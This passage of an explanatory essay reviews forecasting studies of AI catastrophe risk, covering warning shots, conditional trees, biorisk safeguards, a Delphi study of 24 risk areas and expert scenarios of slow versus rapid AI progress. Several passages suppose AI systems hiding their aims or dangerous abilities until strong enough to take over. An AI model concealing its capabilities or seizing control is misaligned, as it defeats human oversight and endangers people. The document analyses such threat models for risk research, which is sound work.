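| Group median | Worried, ten minutes | Worried, one hour | Sceptics, ten minutes | Sceptics, one hour |
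|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of both events by 2030 | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Risk by 2100 if they happen | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| Risk by 2100 if they don't | 23.3% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After an hour's thought, the median worried participant thought two AI disasters by 2030 would be a sign of lower existential risk. Sceptics thought the same disasters would be a sign of much higher risk, because they expected AI to remain under control and society to deal with early problems.

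The worried group probably answered this way partly because visible deaths could persuade governments to regulate AI or companies to slow down. They had just seen the public react to AI in 2023, and one participant cut their forecast from 60% to 30% partly because that reaction made a slowdown more likely. Two disasters on this scale would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction.

The other reason is that such disasters are more likely in some possible worlds than in others. Suppose a forecaster considers two kinds of world equally likely. In the first, dangerous AI systems fail visibly while they are still weak, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 10%. In the second, they hide their aims until they are strong enough to win, and the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 25%. If warning shots happen in 9% of the first kind of world and 1% of the second, then after a warning shot there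 is a 90% chance of being in the first kind. The forecaster's estimate of the risk falls to 13%, even if nobody responds to the warning shot, because it is evidence of being in the safer kind of world.

A participant with the alias Ume reasoned similarly about the METR question. Ume put the risk at 60%, but at only 3% if evaluators found the three dangerous abilities by 2030. An AI that wanted to take over and was capable of it would have little reason to reveal its abilities, so Ume thought a public demonstration would probably come from an AI on humanity's side.

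The warning-shot result is fragile, however. The worried participants' answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, and their median had moved in the opposite direction in the ten-minute version. The longer version also added clarifications, including that a terrorist attack with an AI-designed bioweapon would count. Some people may have lowered their answers because they were thinking of human misuse instead of an AI acting on its own. On a separate ten-minute question about a single disaster, the worried group's median was 32% if it happened and 22% if it didn't.

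### What counted as a catastrophe

All these forecasts use the study's narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which is extinction or a million-year collapse in world output or population. A permanent AI takeover that caused neither would not count.

Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of catastrophe does not require economic output to benefit people. They excluded production by AI outside human control from a separate question about economic growth, but not from this definition. If an AI ran a booming economy for its own purposes and left two million people alive, twice the minimum population, the outcome would still not count as a catastrophe.

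One worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, so the drop doesn't mean they had become more hopeful about keeping control of AI. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, yet its median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20%. Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad. For a reader who counts any permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, the 20% is a minimum.

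A broader definition of catastrophe would not have made the groups agree. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. That gap of 31 percentage points was wider than the 20-point gap between their end-of-project forecasts of existential catastrophe, although the ratio was smaller, at 32 to 1 instead of 167 to 1.

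### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for cruxes by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would be a proximate cause of human extinction by 2100, where extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The interviewees then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this probability.

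An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree. Someone might first consider whether AI developers will have to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and, if so, whether anyone will have built a safe AGI by 2070. Each branch ends with a probability of extinction. Unlike Carlsmith's six premises, the events in a conditional tree are only signs of higher or lower risk, and extinction could happen without any of them.

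The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

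| Question | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or services, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Best of the ten popular questions | 0.28% |

The popular questions are a weak benchmark, since website users may follow a question simply because it is interesting, and nobody had chosen these as signs of extinction risk. The ranking also reflects the views of only eight mostly sceptical forecasters. Experts were more interested in whether AI systems had become highly capable or whether researchers had managed to align them.

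The top question avoids one difficulty with the warning-shot question because it specifies how people respond. Two forecasters could agree about how dangerous AI is but give opposite answers about a warning shot, because one expects deaths to lead to strict regulation and the other expects nothing to change. If the question states that the response fails, they no longer have to guess how people will respond.

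Both studies measure how people expect to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking them from 2030, when it will be clear whether many of the events happened. The 2023 project already gives some reason for doubt. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts sharply within weeks when policymakers began to take notice.

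## Forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

Governments and companies can choose to adopt safeguards, whereas the crux questions of 2023 mostly concerned events that forecasters could only wait for, such as a war or an alarming result from evaluators. In two studies, people estimated the same danger with and without extra safeguards. One study covered human-caused epidemics, and the other covered 24 kinds of risk from AI.

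### A human-caused epidemic in 2028

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* presented estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for several scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. In one, AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab problems. In another, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

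For the influenza scenario, participants also considered two safeguards. The first would require companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The second would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The table shows the experts' medians, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The last column assumes the same risk every year.

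| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Change from baseline | Ratio to baseline | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | | | 1.5% |
| AI matches a top virology team | 1.5% | +1.2 points | 5 | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | +0.95 points | 4.2 | 6.1% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | +0.1 points | 1.3 | 2.0% |

The safeguards lower the risk in the influenza scenario by 0.85 percentage points, which is about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Since each epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, that reduction means at least 850 fewer expected deaths in 2028.

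This design comes close to a full comparison between worlds. The forecasts covered all human-caused epidemics, whether or not AI played a part, so nobody had to decide whether AI was to blame. Forecasters could also account for AI helping health authorities contain an outbreak before it killed 100,000 people. Because the event and the year stayed the same while the stated conditions changed, the difference between two answers estimates the net change in this kind of risk.

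However, the small gap between 0.3% and 0.4% may understate the risk that AI would still add with the safeguards in place, because screening would also hinder people who don't use AI. Suppose the two safeguards would cut the risk to 0.1% in a world where AI never gave non-experts this ability. AI would then add 0.3 points with the safeguards (0.4% minus 0.1%) and 0.95 points without them, so the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk that AI adds, not nine-tenths. Finding the true share would take a fourth forecast, for a world with the safeguards but without the new ability.

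### From one year to five

To convert a constant annual risk *p* into a five-year risk, first calculate the chance of getting through all five years without the event, then subtract it from 1:

Five-year risk = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If the annual risk of such an epidemic is 1.5%, the chance of none in five years is 0.985⁵, or 92.7%, so the chance of at least one is 7.3%. Multiplying the annual risk by five gives 7.5%. This approximation works well for small risks but fails for large ones. For an annual risk of 30%, it gives an impossible 150%, while the correct five-year risk is 83%.

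The ratio between two risks shrinks as the period gets longer, because no probability can exceed 100%. An annual risk of 1.5% is five times as high as one of 0.3%. Over fifty years, the cumulative risks are 53% and 14%, so the ratio falls to 3.8 while the gap grows from 1.2 percentage points to 39.

The five-year figures are only illustrations, because the experts gave forecasts for 2028 alone. If the risk began at 0.3% and doubled every year as AI improved, the five-year total would be 9%, six times the 1.5% in the table. Compounding a constant rate also assumes that the years are independent. Suppose an expert's 1.5% forecast for 2028 means a 10% chance that the world is very dangerous, with an annual risk of 15%, and a 90% chance that there is no risk at all. The five-year risk is then 5.6%, not 7.3%, because extra years add to the chance of an epidemic only if the world is dangerous.

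### What became of the baseline

The 0.3% baseline was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already allowed for some chance that AI would gain the dangerous abilities. It was not a forecast for a world in which AI stays as it is, although the word "baseline" suggests one. To be consistent, an expert who gave AI a 5% chance of matching the virology team in time would have to put the risk if AI failed to do so at about 0.24%. For an expert who gave AI a 15% chance, that risk would be only 0.09%. Using these figures in place of 0.3% would widen the gap between the two worlds only slightly, from 1.2 points to 1.3 or 1.4, but would raise the ratio from 5 to 6 or 17.

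OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virology team by April 2025, before the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts. Most participants had expected AI to do this only after 2030. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* adds that models had begun to overtake experts about a year earlier. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

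Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5% as soon as they learned this. The 0.3% now applied to a future in which AI was probably still years away from a level it had already reached. If the institute had defined the baseline by a fixed level of ability, such as that of the best models in 2024, the baseline would still describe a clear comparison world, though no longer the real one.

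However, 1.5% may not be the right new forecast. To someone who expected this result in the 2030s, hearing that it came by early 2026 would suggest that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought. Their 1.5% may therefore include the effects of other abilities they would then expect AI to have by 2028, as well as the effect of better troubleshooting.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not settle on the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 experts for the probability of almost the same event in 2028. Their definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should make the probability slightly higher. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

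These forecasters then learned that a randomised trial had found no significant benefit from mid-2025 AI systems for novices doing laboratory work. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast was 0.7%.

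The unchanged 0.3% suggests that the jump to 1.5% overstated how much forecasters in general would worry once AI passed the test. It doesn't show that anyone revised an earlier answer, because the two surveys had different samples. A model that can answer difficult questions may still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory, and the trial tested that help more directly.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

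The second study asked about AI risks of every kind. Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran it between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, which collects opinions over several rounds. Experts first answer alone and can explain their reasoning. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the explanations, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation, and the explanations can reveal that two people disagreed only because they had read the question differently. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

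The 24 risk areas come from an MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems make decisions.

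For each area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments to address the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With mitigations, it was at least 5% in every area but stayed above 10% in only five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The table shows five areas with large changes.

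| Risk area | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in points | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

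The drop from 18 areas to five makes the mitigations look more effective than the changes in the percentages do. An area would leave the list if it fell from 10.5% to 9.5%, but dangerous capabilities fell by almost 10 points and stayed on it.

Competitive dynamics and power centralisation started at similar levels of risk, yet the experts thought mitigations would remove more than half of the first risk and less than two-fifths of the second. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the highest risks may have fallen furthest because they had more room to fall, but that can't fully explain this difference. Some of the experts' comments fit the difference. One thought that AI developers could ease competition with a little coordination, such as a shared insurance company that set minimum safety standards. Another called power centralisation stubborn because the companies that build AI are often the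 best placed to profit from it. The contrast is only suggestive, however, because different experts rated the two areas and the margins of error are wide.

The 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* assumes business as usual. The report describes the 18 areas as risky "under current trajectories", which could lead readers to mistake that figure for the experts' forecast of what will happen. Anyone who expects governments to do more should give a lower number for the overall risk. If the two scenarios are equally likely, for instance, the overall risk is about 17%.

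### Catastrophe without mass death

In this study, $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, even if no one died. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after testing the survey and finding that some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

Even a threshold of $100 billion in losses is easy to reach. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would meet it if they were out of work for a year, even if society overall was flourishing. Another judged that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, enough to reach $100 billion over the five years of the forecast. That expert was adding up ordinary losses, while someone else rating the same area might have pictured a single disaster.

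These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts of mass death. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the AI experts' median for 2030 in the 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The different definitions alone could account for much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues give other reasons to expect high answers. Their participants study AI risk, some of them volunteered, and they rated only their own specialities. The study also reports means, which are usually higher than medians on such questions.

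Readers also can't add the 24 figures together, because the areas overlap and some cause others. The 18 areas at 10% or more would alone total at least 180%. A biological weapon that AI helped to design could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A race between companies does most of its harm by leading them to release unsafe systems, and that harm could appear under half a dozen headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, but it could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the largest area, if they all described the same few disasters. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely.

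The experts also had to decide for themselves what to measure AI's harm against. One asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or a contrast with a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function. The estimate makes some patients look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. How many deaths it causes depends on what doctors would use instead. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, abandoning the estimate might save few of them.

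### What each study held fixed

Both studies attach a number to the value of safeguards, but they hold different things constant.

| | Epidemic study | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Event | more than 100,000 deaths in an epidemic | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm |
| Causes counted | any human source | AI, in 24 overlapping areas |
| Period | 2028 | five years from late 2025 |
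| AI's abilities | fixed in each scenario | left to each expert |
| Safeguards | two named measures | "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" |
| Average reported | median | mean |

In the epidemic study, AI can help half of non-experts make influenza whether or not the safeguards are in place. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% therefore estimates how much those two safeguards reduce the risk when AI's ability stays the same. In the Delphi study, AI itself could differ between the scenarios. One expert wrote that much of the reduction in the risk of misaligned AI would come from slowing AI progress, while others may have imagined the same AI with better security. The fall in that risk from 17% to 9% mixes these views, so it can't show how much either approach would help.

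Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a precise one, such as a share of national income, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The forecasts suggest fairly clearly that experts don't think ordinary precautions would be enough, because every area still had at least a 5% risk with the mitigations in place. They are much less useful to a government that has to choose between, say, licensing AI developers and screening DNA orders. The epidemic study gives such a government a figure for a specific package of measures, but only for one kind of disaster and only if AI gains the ability in question.

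The studies also treat the benefits of AI differently. Suppose a safeguard delays an AI system that would have helped doctors contain a laboratory leak, and 200,000 people die. The epidemic study counts those deaths because the leak has a human source. The Delphi study does not clearly count them, since AI did not cause them. If the outbreak were natural, neither study would count the deaths, and the safeguard would appear to have led to no loss of life.

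## Expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. It specifies AI's abilities in 2030 and lets each expert decide how governments and companies respond, whereas the Delphi study varied the safeguards and let each expert decide how capable AI would become. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress. It asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as those caused by AI, so the answers come close to showing a net change in risk.

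### The panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: computer scientists who study AI, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. They looked for people policymakers would probably consult, such as highly cited academics and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same surveys.

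Only about 7% of the candidates on the researchers' lists had taken part by November 2025. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that participants resembled the people on the original lists, which barely changed their main findings. But they could only adjust for observable characteristics, and nobody knows how worried the people who declined were about AI.

The institute ties part of the participants' pay to accuracy. This works well for questions about next year's investment or electricity use, but it helps little with the catastrophe questions, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for more than seventy years. And at most one of the scenarios will happen, so nobody will ever be able to check the forecasts for the others.

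### The scenarios and the forecasts

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. An ability counts if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than one. A moderate scenario lies between the slow and rapid ones. The table combines the Wave 9 summary with details from the institute's 2025 descriptions, as quoted in Bouchard (2025), *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

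| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | A capable assistant to human workers | Matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks |
| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Outcompetes any human engineer |
| Research | Reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Does years of research in days or weeks and finds new cancer cures |
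| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |

The institute used its usual definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the experts' median forecasts for one caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Difference | 0.92 points | 4 points | 8 points |

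Under rapid progress, half of the century's risk falls before 2050. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The experts thought smaller disasters were likely. They gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Many of the experts who gave a 1% or 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 must therefore expect serious accidents or attacks that kill far fewer than 800 million people.

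The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives expert figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without naming a scenario, so these appear to be the unconditional medians. It contrasts them with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. His 25% was for a vaguer and probably broader outcome, so the contrast may exaggerate how much he disagrees with the panel.

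Even the rapid-progress figure of 10% by 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, where they were not asked to assume a rate of progress. Many of the tournament's experts had links to a movement concerned about extinction, which may explain part of the gap.

In its article on Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the cause inconsistently, calling the event both a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and an "AI-related" one. A war over access to AI chips would arguably be related to AI without being directly caused by it. This ambiguity affects the AI-caused forecasts but not the all-cause ones, which is another reason to compare total risk.

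### Does rapid progress reduce other dangers?

The forecast AI-caused risk by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The net change in risk also depends on other dangers, so calculating it requires the all-cause risk in both worlds. The median expert put all-cause risk by 2100 at 15% under rapid progress. The institute's article doesn't give this median for slow progress, but it reports that the median share of total risk experts attributed to AI was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

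To find these shares, the institute first divided each respondent's AI-caused risk by the same respondent's all-cause risk, then took the median of the results. Three invented forecasters for the slow world show why the order matters:

| Forecaster | AI-caused risk | All-cause risk | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Omar | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| Priya | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 2% | 5% | 30% |

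Dividing the median AI-caused risk by the median all-cause risk gives 40%, but this combines Omar's estimate of AI risk with Nadia's estimate of all-cause risk. None of the three thinks that AI accounts for 40% of the risk. The median of their individual shares is 30%, which is Priya's share. Individual shares also give equal weight to people who disagree about the level of risk. Someone who answers 0.01% for AI and 0.02% for all causes has the same 50% share as someone who answers 20% and 40%.

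A rough calculation can fill in the missing figure. If AI accounts for 30% of the total risk under slow progress and AI-caused risk is 2%, all-cause risk is about 6.7%. Subtracting AI-caused risk from all-cause risk then gives the background risk in each world:

| By 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused risk | 2% | 10% | +8 points |
| Background risk (rough estimate) | 4.7% | 5% | +0.3 points |
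| All-cause risk | 6.7% (rough estimate) | 15% | +8.3 points |

On these figures, background risk hardly changes, so total risk rises by close to the 8 points that AI alone adds. But total risk rises by a factor of about 2.2, while AI-caused risk rises by a factor of five.

The 6.7% could easily be wrong, because dividing or subtracting medians doesn't reliably give the median of the result. For the three invented forecasters, the same calculation would also give 6.7%, although their median all-cause risk is 5%. The method does work for rapid progress, where dividing 10% by 67% gives 14.9%, almost exactly the reported 15%. But the "roughly 30%" share is rounded. If it were 25%, all-cause risk under slow progress would be 8% and background risk would be 6%, so background risk would be one percentage point lower under rapid progress. If it were 35%, background risk under slow progress would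 be 3.7%, so background risk would be 1.3 points higher under rapid progress.

The panel's answers therefore can't show whether experts expect rapid progress to slightly reduce or slightly increase other dangers, but they suggest that experts probably don't expect a large reduction. If total risk were 15% under slow progress, as it is under rapid progress, AI's 2% would be about 13% of the total. The experts' median estimate of AI's share was more than twice that.

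The institute could settle the matter by subtracting each expert's estimate of all-cause risk under slow progress from their estimate under rapid progress, then reporting the median of those differences. It must already have these estimates, since it couldn't have calculated the slow-world shares without them.

### What the slow scenario leaves in

AGI can still arrive after 2030 in the slow scenario, so the 8.3 points do not measure the risk that AGI adds. The panel's Wave 8 answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggest that it probably would arrive. The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, with a running cost at most five times that of human labour.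 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median forecast for the date of that agreement, if it ever happens, was 2050.

If rapid progress has a 25% chance and always leads to AGI by 2100, an overall 80% chance of AGI by then requires about a 73% chance in the other cases. Much of the slow scenario's 2% could therefore be the risk from AGI built in the 2050s or later. A forecaster might put AI-caused risk in the slow scenario at 2.5% if AGI arrives by 2100 and 0.5% if it doesn't, which averages to 2% with a 75% chance of AGI. Rapid progress would then add 9.5 percentage points of AI-caused risk relative to a world without AGI by 2100, compared with 8 points relative to the slow scenario as a whole.

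The scenarios also differ in more than speed, because someone told that progress was slow will wonder why. Perhaps the technology proved difficult, or perhaps a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories that make most advanced chips. Suppose a forecaster gives the first explanation an 80% chance, with all-cause risk of 5%, and the second a 20% chance, with all-cause risk of 13%. The average for the slow scenario is 6.6%. But a government could slow AI deliberately without starting a war, which might bring about a world closer to the first explanation. Compared with that world's 5%, rapid progress adds 10 points to all-cause risk, rather than the 8.4 it adds to the average. A forecaster could also overestimate the effect of speed, for instance by assuming that rapid progress means governments have failed to cooperate, and blaming the speed for dangers that come from their rivalry.

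Neither scenario specifies what governments do, so the 10% under rapid progress includes the effect of whatever action each expert expected. It isn't a forecast for a world without regulation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension came too late to affect the forecasts, and it didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

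### The dispute over the scenario weights

Combining forecasts for separate scenarios into an overall forecast requires the probability of each scenario. In the first survey in 2025, the institute instead asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

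Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning could be 80% or 90%. Likewise, an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the paper, replied that the institute can score forecasts of the panel's future opinion. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count the panelists' votes. The 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring used a similar idea. Murphy defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed that the report should say they referred to the scenario that "best matches" reality. The institute later went further and revised the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists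 to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard was right about this. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. The expert predicts that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The average share the expert should expect is:

(10% × 80%) + (90% × 15%) = 21.5%

This expert's answer would be close to the panel's average of 23%, although their probability of rapid progress is less than half that. The answer generally matches the expert's probability of rapid progress only if they give the average share and expect the whole panel to judge correctly. Some participants may also have overlooked the distinction and given their probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The 23% probably averages answers to different questions.

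The panel's AGI forecasts give another reason for doubt. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AI that matched the best humans at mental tasks by 2030 would almost certainly count as AGI, so a 23% chance of such AI by 2030 is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI nine years later. The conflict isn't conclusive, because the 23% is a mean from 2025 and the 20% comes from medians in 2026. A world could also fall well short of the rapid scenario and still match it better than the other scenarios.

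At first sight, the catastrophe forecasts seem to support the 23%. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give exactly the unconditional 2% by 2050:

(75% × 1%) + (25% × 5%) = 2%

The same calculation for 2030 gives a 24% chance. But these calculations leave out moderate progress, which the average expert expected about half the panel to choose. Including it shows how much depends on the weights:

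| Assumed chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Implied risk by 2050 under moderate progress |
|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 1.2% |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 2.2% |

Moderate progress is hardly more dangerous than slow progress under the weights that the institute first reported, but more than twice as dangerous under the other, invented weights. A government deciding whether to prevent only the fastest progress or to slow AI down more generally would draw opposite conclusions from these two results. The figures for slow and rapid progress don't depend on the weights, but an overall risk calculated from them does.

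Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario assumes too much progress, and that people who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option. Offering this scenario as the slowest choice might also lead others to expect more progress. Murphy replied that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. These objections matter for the catastrophe forecasts because experts who imagined different kinds of slow progress were estimating the risk in different worlds.

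### Wave 10 and the benefits of AI

From 16 June to 7 July 2026, the panel forecast some of AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The table shows the experts' median forecasts for health.

| | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
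| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also expected economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. In emerging and developing economies, they expected about 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. They also estimated how much American chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median estimate was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 under rapid progress.

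Rapid progress would therefore prevent about 1.15 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, while adding roughly 8.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The two numbers can't be subtracted, because one is a number of deaths in a single year and the other is a probability over most of a century. The catastrophe forecasts also don't include the deaths from these diseases. Together the three diseases kill far less than a tenth of humanity in five years, so they could kill a million more people every year without changing all-cause risk as the panel measures it.

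Expected deaths could serve as a common unit. With a world population of eight billion, 8.3 points of additional catastrophe risk means at least 66 million expected deaths. Suppose the gap between the two worlds in deaths from the diseases grows steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, then stays there until 2100. Rapid progress would then prevent about 69 million deaths, slightly more than the minimum it would be expected to cause.

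This near balance depends on the assumptions. If the typical catastrophe killed half of humanity instead of a tenth, expected deaths would rise to about 330 million. If health programmes in the slow world caught up steadily between 2050 and 2070, rapid progress would prevent only 23 million deaths from the three diseases. The calculation also leaves out every other illness that AI might help to cure, and the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct.

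Counting deaths also treats saving a child from malaria as equal to saving a 90-year-old from a catastrophe. Counting years of life would capture that difference and could include the longer life expectancy. The benefits would look much smaller if measured by life satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the global average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Some forecasters doubted that people would share the new wealth widely, and some feared AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

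## Forecasts conditional on a policy or a pause

The Forecasting Research Institute specified what AI could do and left each expert on its panel to guess how governments would respond. In a smaller project in 2023, about 20 people instead met for two days to estimate how particular policies would change the risk from AI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

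### The 2023 workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports forecasts based on four scenarios for 2030, which the workshop's organisers wrote. In one, society has chosen to stop at AI not much more capable than GPT-4. In another, a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers wrote questions about the most important developments and the policies that might affect them. Teams of AI researchers, policy experts and professional forecasters then gave probabilities. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and the published figures are medians.

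The participants expected little from governments:

| Policy | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs | 16% by 2030 |
| Limits on computing capacity | 15% by 2027 |
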